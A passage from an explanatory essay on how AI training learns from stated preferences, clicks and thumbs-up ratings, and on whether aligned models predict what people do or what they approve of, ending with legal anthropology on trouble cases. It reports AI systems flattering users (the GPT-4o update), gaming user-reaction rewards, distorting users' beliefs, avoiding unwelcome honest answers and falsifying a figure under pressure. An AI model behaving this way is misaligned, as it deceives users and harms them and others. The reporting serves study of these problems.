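Several of these failures come from asking vague questions. People who want short answers can say so, and the PRISM comments suggest they mean it, so a settings page should ask about length as well as being "informative". It could also ask people who want the truth whether they would like sources, expert opinion or a range of views, and whether a preference applies always or only on request. For preferences that are hard to describe, asking people to make a few difficult choices may work better than giving them a blank text box. An assistant could then draft a description from those choices for the person to correct. Nobody in the lottery experiment had the chance to correct such a description, so it is still only a guess that people would recognise a good description of themselves.

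Better questions can also separate opinions from answers that people give just to fill in the form. Survey researchers have long known that results change a good deal when respondents can say "I don't know", and a rating form could offer the same option. Repeating some items shows how stable a person's answers are, and asking people why their answers changed would help distinguish second thoughts from fatigue.

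But the people whose views disappeared from the tuned survey models had already answered clearly, and no rewording would have kept their views in. Those views were lost in training, where the loss is hard to reverse. When Ziaei rewarded a smaller model for reproducing the whole range of answers, the variation in its answers fell to 21% of the human figure, lower than with any other method in the study. Mixing in answers from a model without survey tuning raised the best model from 51% to 62% on a separate set of answers, but the figure for Nigeria was still 36%.

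Better questions also can't settle whether an assistant should follow a person's written prompt or their earlier choices when both are sincere but conflict. The two pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of the lottery decisions. When Ellis and Huang gave both to the same agent, Claude followed the written prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time, so the two assistants could choose different lotteries for the same person from the same information.

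## Clicks and thumbs-up as training data for AI

If people's answers are a poor guide to what they do, a developer could train an AI on their behaviour instead. Social media companies have done this for years. In April 2023, Twitter (now called X) chose what to put at the top of each user's feed by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. A program like this learns from revealed preferences, which a platform can collect in huge numbers without surveying anyone. Platforms also earn most of their revenue from advertising (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025), so they make more money when people stay longer, whether or not those people are glad they stayed.

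### What Twitter's ranking promoted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter users wanted the posts that this ranking gave them. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers mixed these in random order with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. For each tweet, they asked how its author seemed to feel, how it made the reader feel, and whether the reader wanted to see tweets like it. If the reader called a tweet political, the researchers also asked about its slant and hostility.

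| What participants reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with the newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward a political opponent | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

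The differences are in standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet from the algorithm above 68% of the newest tweets.

Across all tweets, people liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more than the newest tweets. But training on engagement failed on political tweets, where people said they wanted the algorithm's choices less than the newest ones. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than with a newest-first feed, so time spent did not show that they wanted the algorithm's political tweets.

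Milli and colleagues then worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have contained. They scored each person's twenty or so tweets 1 for "yes, show me these", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose, and they made readers happier. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

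This side effect suggests the answers were sincere, because someone trying to impress the researchers would probably have rejected insults to opponents as well. It also means that a platform that ranked posts this way might give people a calmer feed with few opposing views. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer and people did not see more from their own side. But that version relied on the researchers' preference for civility as well as the users' preferences.

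On Facebook, Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preferences did. The difference may be because many Americans think it wrong to favour their own race, but few think it wrong to favour their own party. If so, a feed based on stated preferences will reduce only the biases that its users disapprove of.

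Nobody scrolled through the stated-preference feed, and the algorithm had already picked about half the tweets available for it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer experiment that changed what people saw for two months. In one feed, the researchers again decided what to demote, giving less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters and more to constructive conversation. People saw less toxic content than with an engagement-based feed and enjoyed the platform about as much, though the evidence of enjoyment came from weekly surveys.

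### The GPT-4o update

Companies that run AI assistants can learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of each answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This led OpenAI to change the model's standing instructions by 27 April and begin restoring the earlier version the next day.

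During training, a model's answers are scored on several criteria, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

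An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main score gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the score based on thumbs gives them 5 and 9. If thumbs count for a fraction w of the total, the honest answer gets 8 − 3w and the flattering one gets 6 + 3w. The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below one third. Above that, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main score still ranks it lower. OpenAI did not publish the real weighting of its scores or separate results for the thumbs data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the buttons.

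Before the release, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. It had judged that response partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used to train the model. If users reward flattery, such a trial will make a flattering model look like an improvement.

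OpenAI then said it would block future releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some updates early. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but it did not promise to stop using the feedback buttons.

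### Between a statement and an act

A thumbs-up is partly conduct, because users give it unprompted in ordinary life, whereas the PRISM participants rated answers because researchers had asked them to. It is also a statement, since all it does is express approval. Users usually give it before they have followed the advice or learned whether it was good, and they don't say why. A woman who gives a thumbs-up to a draft message to her ex-husband may mean that it is well written, that he deserves it, or that reading it cheered her up.

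In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions", which users could leave on its messages. In a live test, a moderately trained version earned 9.7% more than the original, and an aggressively trained version earned 28% more. The gains were largest in role-play, companionship and relationship support. The aggressive version also started ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to leave Love Reactions on goodbyes.

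*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows more directly how approval can mislead. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or did not. People who talked to the flattering model rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. That willingness was a stated intention, and nobody checked who later apologised. Still, a developer with only the quality ratings would have chosen the flattering model without knowing its effect on the other person in the quarrel.

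### Why conduct is not endorsement

People endorse an act if they approve of it when they think about it. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts. One is content with his addiction, while the other hates it and wishes he did not want the drug. If both take the drug every day, logs of their behavior will look the same.

Temptation produces the same ambiguity in milder cases. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who enjoys scrolling through social media while eating snacks but knows that neither is good for them. Habit can also keep people doing something they no longer enjoy. Someone who opens an app forty times a day may have decided to do so only once or twice, but the log will contain forty entries that count in the app's favor.

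People can also choose only among what is available. Poor Kabyle families sometimes married cousins to each other because they could not afford any other wedding. Twitter users can decide whom to follow but have little control over which posts they see from those accounts, so someone who follows a cousin for her baby photos may also see her political posts. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users struggled to make their recommendations match their stated preferences even when the platform gave them controls.

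Ignorance is harder to detect, because people who do not know something has gone wrong have no reason to complain. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI system to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, had rated. They looked for conversations that might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by agreeing that strangers were persecuting them or by writing messages for them to send to a partner. Such conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average. Severe cases were rare in ordinary use, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

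The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values on the AI's words or judgements got far fewer thumbs-up than average. Some of these people had sent messages the AI drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The low ratings are partly a product of the method, since expressions of regret were among the signs used to classify these conversations. But when people had apparently come to believe something false, their ratings were above average, because they were satisfied and didn't realize it was false.

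Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. So a reward model need not copy the bias in raw thumbs data, but this one did little to reduce disempowering answers. The researchers allow that some people may really want to defer to an AI, in which case their approval would be an endorsement.

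### When the system shapes the behaviour

A recommendation program also influences the behavior it learns from. Suppose a reader clicks on 30% of the angry posts she sees and 20% of the calm ones. Her feed starts half angry and half calm, and each day the program fills it in proportion to the previous day's clicks. The ratio of angry to calm posts grows by a factor of 1.5 a day. After five days it is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which makes 88% of her feed angry. That day, 92% of her clicks will be on angry posts, although her tastes have not changed.

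A program could avoid this mistake by dividing clicks by the number of posts it had shown, which would still give 30% and 20%. This division doesn't help once the feed changes what people do. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, and that writers may learn to post whatever gets attention. The algorithm may therefore have already influenced the newest-first feeds in their study, in which case the comparison understates its effect.

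Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, model this loop mathematically and argue that ranking by popularity fuels misinformation and polarisation. The evidence for lasting effects on attitudes is weaker. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) changed the ranking of people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on how users felt about the other political side up to three months later. Their experiment could not show what would happen if everyone's feed changed and writers adapted.

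### The economist's reply

Economists have usually trusted choices more than surveys, because choosing means giving something up. Someone who buys an opera ticket gives up money and an evening, while a survey respondent can claim to love opera without giving up either. This explains the Milwaukee employers' behavior well. Telling an interviewer that they would hire Chad committed them to nothing, but calling back an applicant with a criminal record took time and perhaps involved some risk.

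The argument that actions are better evidence than words because they take more effort applies much less to clicks and thumbs-up, which take almost as little effort as talk. An economist could answer that people give up hours to Twitter, and that users who disliked the algorithm could have switched to the newest-first feed. This is a fair point about the feed as a whole, since participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. But users couldn't combine the algorithm's choice of sports posts with the newest-first feed's political posts. And an hour on Twitter is usually the result of many small decisions to read one more post.

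Even acts that involve heavy losses can mislead. In a group of about 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, people who had accepted an AI's false claims appeared to act on them, in some cases ending relationships or losing money. Those losses are good evidence that they meant it, but no evidence that they would have done the same if they had known the truth. The loss may also fall on someone else, as it did on the Black applicants in Milwaukee, and employers' willingness to discriminate is no reason for a program to copy them.

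So a developer has good reason to give a cancelled subscription more weight than a click. The weight should depend on the price, but also on what the person knew and what else they could have chosen.

### Asking again later

One way to deal with temptation and ignorance is to ask people for their judgement after they have seen the results. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea with a shopping assistant. If a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution rates the assistant before the purchase arrives, the rating depends on what the customer expects to get, so the assistant can raise it by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. If the customer gives the rating after learning what the television can do, the false claim does not raise it.

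The researchers trained one model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with a larger language model standing in for the customers. They had 200 people use one of the two models to shop for products with specified features. Each person's "true utility" was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $500 when a suitable product cost $400 scored 0.8.

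| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the honest model. The study is good evidence that later feedback can correct a false impression. But the researchers had told people what they needed, and people saw the outcome within minutes and could easily check it. Someone who leaves a partner on an AI's advice may not know for years whether the advice was right, and will never find out what would have happened if they had stayed.

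More ambitiously, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train for long-term wellbeing. Users could choose whether they wanted the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them. Those who agreed would answer questions days or weeks later about matters such as regret and progress toward their goals. For example, a person might ask every few days whether someone who seldom replies is still interested. The answer "They're probably just busy" may get a good rating each time and still keep the person waiting for months. Developers could penalise that pattern by comparing whole series of conversations.

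Critics may object that such follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive, and that a company should not decide what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, receive reasons for any disagreement and be able to overrule the assistant. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, also want developers to train for long-term effects, but report that the people who set training objectives rarely receive evidence about those effects. Neither group trained a model to test its proposal, so the shopping experiment is still the closest thing to a test.

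Social media companies have already tried to look beyond the next click. Denton and colleagues write that the companies mostly did this by measuring whether users kept coming back. Coming back is also conduct, and habit can produce it as easily as satisfaction can. Using this measure might also reward flattery, since the people who talked to the flattering AI about their quarrels were more willing to return to it.

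Asking about regret would be better, but it works only if people realize that something went wrong. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them when the conversation ended. If asked a month later, some of them might be just as pleased with the advice.

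## Whether AI models describe what people do or what they approve of

Developers train assistants to give answers people approve of, and this may also change what the assistants predict people will do. If a tenant asks how a landlord will respond to an offer, the assistant might describe how a reasonable landlord should respond. Researchers can test for this by comparing a base model with the aligned model made from it.

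In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 such pairs on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In one game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In another, a seller who knew whether a product was good sent a message to a buyer, who decided whether to buy it. In a third, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. The rest were matrix games, in which each player chooses between two options. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

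The models did not play. Each received the rules, the person's role and a record of the game so far, which broke off just before the person's decision. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Suppose it gives "accept" 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, and spreads the rest over words that are not decisions. The predicted probability that the person accepts is then

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

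Shapira and colleagues left out pairs in which either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the probability on average, and pairs in which both models predicted badly. For each remaining pair, they compared how strongly the two models' predictions correlated with what people had done. In the repeated games, the correlation was higher for the base model in 213 comparisons and for the aligned model in 22. Aligned models did better more often when people made a decision only once.

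| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, ten rounds | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Some of these wins were narrow. Among the larger models, the base model's correlation was typically 0.36 higher in bargaining but only 0.11 higher in the repeated matrix games.

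The format of the prompt does not explain the result. Assistants normally receive text with markers that show whose turn it is. In the main comparison, the aligned models received these markers and the base models received plain text. Base models still won five times as often as aligned models when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the markers, which the base models had never been trained on. In bargaining and negotiation, base models also won 105 comparisons to 3 when the prompt told both models to predict what a human would do, so the aligned models were not simply giving their own preferred move.

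### What changes after the first round

Aligned models also predicted better in the first round of the longer games, by 61 comparisons to 32 in bargaining and by smaller margins in negotiation and persuasion. So training had not simply damaged their ability to predict people. From the second round on, however, base models predicted better in bargaining, by 82 comparisons to 4.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment gives models a "normative bias". They argue that people behave much as theory recommends in simple one-round games, but in longer games they bluff, retaliate and hold grudges, which raters would not approve of. As evidence, the researchers calculated the Nash equilibrium of each one-round game, the set of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The aligned models' predictions correlated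 with it more strongly than the base models' did, at 0.41 compared with 0.28.

The study shows that aligned models are worse at predicting people who have a history with each other. It does not show that they predict approved conduct in place of real conduct, because it did not measure which moves people approved of. A Nash equilibrium is a different kind of norm. It is what a self-interested player should do, and people may disapprove of it. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the equilibrium is to betray the other player.

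There may be a simpler reason for base models' advantage in repeated play. The record of a long game includes the player's own earlier decisions, and a base model, trained only to continue text, may just be better at continuing one player's run of refusals. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated play causes the advantage.

A much larger comparison fits this explanation. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted the participants' responses better than their aligned versions in almost every comparison and in every type of experiment, including those on reasoning and language. This seems to conflict with the lottery result, but each transcript covers a whole session, so most predictions come after many earlier choices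 by the same person. The two studies also scored the models differently. Binz and colleagues penalised overconfident predictions, whereas a correlation mostly does not. Overconfidence cannot fully explain the aligned models' worse results, because their best guesses were also less accurate.

The average difference in this study for models trained to follow instructions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations. But in Qwen models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the base models improved.

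Another limit of Shapira and colleagues' games is that people played only against language models. Most players did not know this, and those in the matrix games knew only that it was possible. Shapira and colleagues think this makes it less likely that people changed their behaviour. But the players were responding to a language model's offers and arguments, and they might bargain differently with a person. All 120 pairs were also open models, because outsiders cannot test the base versions of models that companies keep private. A model that predicts people's choices in games well may also predict little else, since the Tsimane's offers in games were such a poor guide to how they shared food and work.

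### Why training on approval has this effect

Part of the explanation is mathematical. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start from the standard formula for what this kind of training aims at:

new share of an answer ∝ old share × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose that 40% of people would answer a question at length and 60% briefly, that a model matches them exactly, and that raters' approval adds one point to the reward for long answers. With β at 1, the trained model will give long answers 64% of the time. Any reward that differs between answers will move such a model away from what people do. If the model starts out unlike people, approval could bring it closer, but only if it happens to favour the answers the model gives too rarely. Yuan and colleagues looked for this pattern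 in three sets of human preferences and found no consistent sign of it.

They then trained models on answers that people had written and voted on. Models that learned more from the popular answers predicted new human answers less well than models that learned equally from all of them. So did models that learned more from the unpopular answers and models for which the researchers shuffled the answers' weights at random. A model can therefore become less like people whether or not the favoured answers are the ones people approve of. This weakens the case for a specifically normative bias, but it does not explain why aligned models predicted one-off choices better.

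### Reporting a friend to the police

Asking models about norms and conduct separately is a more direct way to find out whether they distinguish the two. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (April 2026) gave six models 1,296 prompts in which someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The offences ranged from minor to critical, for example from padding a travel claim by $20 to padding a budget by $20,000, and the offenders ranged from strangers to members of the witness's family. A third of the prompts asked whether it is right to report the offence, a third asked whether people do report it, and a third asked "Do you report it in that situation?"

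The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen3 model. On average, they answered more than 90% of the time that reporting was right, and also more than 90% of the time that they would do it themselves. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and much less often when the offender was a friend or relative. For instance, when a witness's best friend had broken into a house, o3-mini answered that reporting was right because friendship should not outweigh the duty to act. When asked what people do, it answered that they would not report, out of loyalty.

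The models' own decisions followed the stated norm, even though their predictions took loyalty into account. But these decisions are answers about an imaginary situation, like the Milwaukee employers' answers about Chad. Two versions of the open model OLMo did not fit the pattern. They answered that reporting was right about 80% of the time and that people did it about 12% of the time, and their own decisions fell in between, at 61% and 53%. The study included no base models, so it cannot show that alignment produced the pattern.

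Very little human data supports the predictions. The researchers had four annotators judge 80 of the scenarios, and reported that the models' answers agreed well with theirs. But they asked the annotators whether each case *should* be reported, which is a question about the norm, so the agreement does not show that the models correctly predicted what witnesses do. Earlier research on witnesses supports the general direction of the predictions, since it found that people are more likely to report serious offences and less likely to report people close to them. Nobody knows whether witnesses would report a fifth, half or four fifths of the cases in these scenarios, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say how accurate the predictions are.

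Loyalty can also be a norm, and not just a lapse from the norm of reporting, much as father-love was not just a lapse from mother-right in the Trobriands. Many people think that a good brother does not call the police over a padded travel claim. The study's discussion raises this point, citing traditions in which a person's duties depend on their relationships. So a model that decides to report the brother may be following one norm and breaking another that many of its users also hold.

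### Values models state and choices they make

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the values models endorse with the options they pick. The researchers gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, then turned 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option expressed a different value. The models' questionnaire scores correlated only weakly with how often they picked each value, at 0.32 on average. For 47 people who took both tests, the correlation was 0.41. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between the models and the people means little.

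The models agreed with one another far more than people did. Any two models' choices, American or Chinese, correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between two people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The people's average choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99. A researcher who used these models to simulate a town would therefore reproduce the residents' average choices but not the differences between residents.

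*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) had four models write advice instead of picking from a list. For each scenario, a model first stated whether advice should encourage each of the same ten values, discourage it or stay neutral. Another AI system then judged which values the written advice supported. On a scale where 1 means the advice perfectly matched what the model had stated, the models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, and random answers scored about 0.30. Having the model reason step by step before writing lowered the score for three of the four.

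This score probably exaggerates the gap, because it counts advice that never mentions a value as neutral toward that value. Suppose a model states that advice should encourage security and then helps someone word an apology. The model loses marks for leaving security out, even though its advice doesn't conflict with security.

The choice of permitted answers can matter even more. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of values and then between actions in dilemmas. Usually, the model must pick a side. When the researchers let models answer "equal" or "depends" about the values, and excluded those answers, the match between values and actions rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, many models hardly ever chose an action, and the match fell to around zero or below.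 A figure for the gap therefore means little unless readers know which answers were allowed.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked about the same situation twice to avoid comparing broad values with particular choices. In one scenario, a hospital will earn a bonus and save three jobs if its average emergency wait is under 30 minutes, but the real average is 38. The small open model OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that an administrator named Dana should enter the real figure. When asked to act as Dana, however, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

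The scenarios were selected because the model's choices in them were mixed or went against its judgement. In 19% of them, the model mostly did what it had judged wrong, compared with 10% of matching scenarios without the pressure. Some of that 10% probably came from the procedure, since the model could reason before judging but had to choose its action by giving a single letter. The increase under pressure was only just detectable in this count, though clearer in the underlying token probabilities.

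Meta and the research institute Ai2 each built an assistant from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Meta's had the gap, but Ai2's, Tulu 3, showed no detectable gap, so developers can make this inconsistency more or less likely through the training they add. Reasoning about the stakes brought both models that had the gap closer to their own judgement, unlike the reasoning in Rakshit and colleagues' study. But it also moved OLMo toward the written rule even when following the rule would harm someone.

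### Results on newer models

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. Huang and colleagues tested ten, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-4. Rakshit and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Studies of newer models have measured somewhat different things.

*Value Leakage* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Claude models. In a task about choosing activities, the models' choices agreed fairly well with what they said. Their stated preferences usually predicted their choices better than their stated judgements of what was good for the user, though the two kinds of statement were closely related.

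In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) objected that many tests of what models do are only hypothetical. They had 20 models, up to GPT-5.4, begin whichever task the model picked. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one an estimated 14% of the time. The researchers did not ask the models how much they valued honesty, so the study did not measure a gap between stated values and behavior, but a questionnaire about honesty could easily miss this avoidance.

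In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time, the same rate as random booking, and GPT-5.5 did so only 19% of the time. When the instructions described a travel company that cared about animals, the rates rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The low rates are weak evidence of indifference to animals, because the researchers had written the harmful outing to be the closest match to the customer's request. A human agent might also book a bullfight for someone who asked for an authentic Seville spectacle. The rise is more informative because it shows that a model may act on a value only when someone mentions it.

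### Giving advice and predicting people

An assistant that follows the norm may be doing what it should. If someone asks whether to report a friend who has put a stranger in hospital, the fact that some witnesses keep quiet is no reason to do the same. Yuan and colleagues add that more human-like models could make impersonation and manipulation easier. On this view, developers partly intended the gap between aligned models and what people ordinarily do.

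The same training causes trouble when someone needs a prediction. Suppose a company asks an assistant whether its staff will report colleagues who pad their expenses. If the assistant answers with what staff think they should do rather than what they would do, the company may cancel its audits and rely on a hotline that no one calls. A social scientist who tests a new policy on simulated citizens could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

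I think both readings are right, because they apply to different questions. The whistleblower study suggests that aligned models can distinguish these questions when a user states them explicitly, so asking "what do people do?" as well as "what is right?" should help. This will not always be enough, since the aligned models in the bargaining games did badly even when told to predict a human. Describing the person may not help either, as Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as a participant's age and nationality hardly changed how well models predicted that participant's responses.

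A base model is often better for simulations, though not for one-off decisions of the kind in which aligned models did better. Training on what people do is more promising. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, a model further trained on human responses in experiments, predicted people better than it had before that training, even in tasks that were new to it. Yuan and colleagues found that training directly on human answers restored more of the human variety than asking a model to play a person did. The predictions still need to be checked against records of conduct, which the whistleblower study did not have.

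Good advice often needs to cover both what is right and what people are likely to do. A woman deciding whether to report her brother may want to know whether reporting him is right and whether her sister is likely to support her. She would also need to know how her family treats people who report relatives, which none of the study's three questions covered.

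## Learning norms from what people punish

To find out how a family treats members who report relatives, a researcher could ask what happened the last time somebody did it. Karl Llewellyn, a law professor, and E. Adamson Hoebel, an anthropologist, built a method on questions like this in *The Cheyenne Way* (1941), a study of the Cheyenne of the American Great Plains. They described three ways to study unwritten law: collecting the rules people state, describing what people normally do, and examining how people dealt with "trouble cases", which are disputes and grievances. They trusted trouble cases most because a dispute tests whether people will act on a rule. The anthropologist P. H. Gulliver later dated the beginning of modern legal anthropology to their book, according to *E. Adamson Hoebel and the Anthropology of Law* (1973).

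In one of the book's best-known cases, a man borrowed a horse from his friend Wolf Lies Down, who was away, and left his own bow and arrow in the lodge to show who had it. A year later he had still not brought it back. Wolf Lies Down asked the chiefs of his military society, the Elk Soldiers, what to do, and they sent for the borrower. He explained that he had been away longer than he expected, returned the horse and offered another. The chiefs then announced a new rule against borrowing horses without asking. If anyone took a horse this way, the Elk Soldiers would get it back, and they would whip him if he tried to keep it.

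The rule did not exist when the borrower took the horse, and Wolf Lies Down did not object when he found the bow and arrow. Someone who knew only the chiefs' announcement would wrongly conclude that the borrower had broken an established rule. A list of punishments would leave out the case because nobody punished the borrower.

Llewellyn and Hoebel did not witness such events. Their book covers the years 1820 to 1880 and draws on the memories of Cheyenne living on a reservation in Montana in 1935 and 1936 (Cardesín 2001, *Enseñando al hombre blanco, abogando por la justicia india*). Disputes with a memorable ending were probably more likely to survive fifty years of retelling.

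### Six shillings for a shirt

In *Trouble-Cases and Trouble-Less Cases in the Study of Customary Law*, Holleman (1973) recalls trying all three approaches on one question as a student in Zululand, South Africa, in 1938. A woman had bought a goat with money she earned by making clay pots. He asked a headman and several other men whether the goat was hers. They said it was, but because her husband owned her, the goat was really his and he could sell it without asking her. They all agreed that this was Zulu law.

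When he asked for an example of a husband who had done this, they answered "never", because such a man would be like a thief stealing from his wife. The headman patiently explained that they had told him the truth about the law, but that a man who wanted to live in peace with his wife would discuss such things with her first.

Some time later, Holleman came across a husband who had sold some of his wife's chickens. He had asked her first, but she had refused and accused him of chasing beer and other women. While she was visiting her family, he sold the chickens for six shillings and ninepence and spent six shillings on a khaki shirt. When she came home, she attacked him with a wooden ladle, kicked over a cooking pot and went to stay with friends.

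She demanded the money at a public hearing. The headman said the case was about more than chickens. He told the wife she had not listened well enough to her husband, told the husband he had neglected her, and sent them both home with a warning. He did not say whether a husband could sell his wife's property.

The husband then went to work in the mines of Johannesburg and sent home thirty shillings. His brother gave the wife five of them to buy a young goat, because everyone remembered that her chickens had helped to buy the shirt. The headman had not ordered this payment, so a record of his judgments would not include it. But the payment probably shows more clearly than the scolding did that the husband's family thought he owed her something.

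### The wrong rule about land

Holleman valued trouble cases but objected to relying on them so heavily. Most people avoid disputes most of the time, and some parts of life produce far fewer than others. Among the Shona of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, he found many quarrels over marriage payments but hardly any over land, although people knew who should give way to whom.

Holleman would have learned the wrong rule from one of the few land disputes he found. In 1946 a man he calls M was preparing to farm a plot that another man, N, had left eight to ten years earlier, when N said he meant to come back. Holleman had already discussed this situation with several groups as a hypothetical problem, and they had all said that the man who first cleared the land would win. But the headman let M have the plot, on the grounds that N had never told him he wanted to return. Some of the people who had stated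 the opposite rule now said the decision was right.

Several months later, Holleman's assistant came back from a beer party where N had caused trouble. People there had said that such behaviour was why the headman had preferred M. N had been an unpleasant neighbour, and nobody wanted him back. Tswana litigants often left a norm unstated because everyone shared it, but here the court left out the reason for its decision.

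Holleman had also seen several newcomers give up land to former users without argument. He called these "trouble-less cases" and thought researchers should use them to check trouble cases. Many such transactions take place in front of a headman or family elders who could object. If they watch a man hand over cattle and say nothing, their silence suggests they think he is acting properly, though it is weaker evidence if objecting would have started a feud.

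Leopold Pospíšil had tried to measure how well rules predict judgments among the Kapauku of New Guinea. He wrote down about 120 rules with the help of informants and compared them with actual disputes. More than half the outcomes did not follow the rule, but people usually accepted them as just. Pospíšil therefore excluded from his definition of law any rule that no decision had confirmed. Holleman thought the comparison was unfair, because each rule dealt with a single issue and real disputes usually involve several. The quarrel over the chickens supports his view, since the headman had to consider the whole marriage.

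### What Ju/'hoansi criticised

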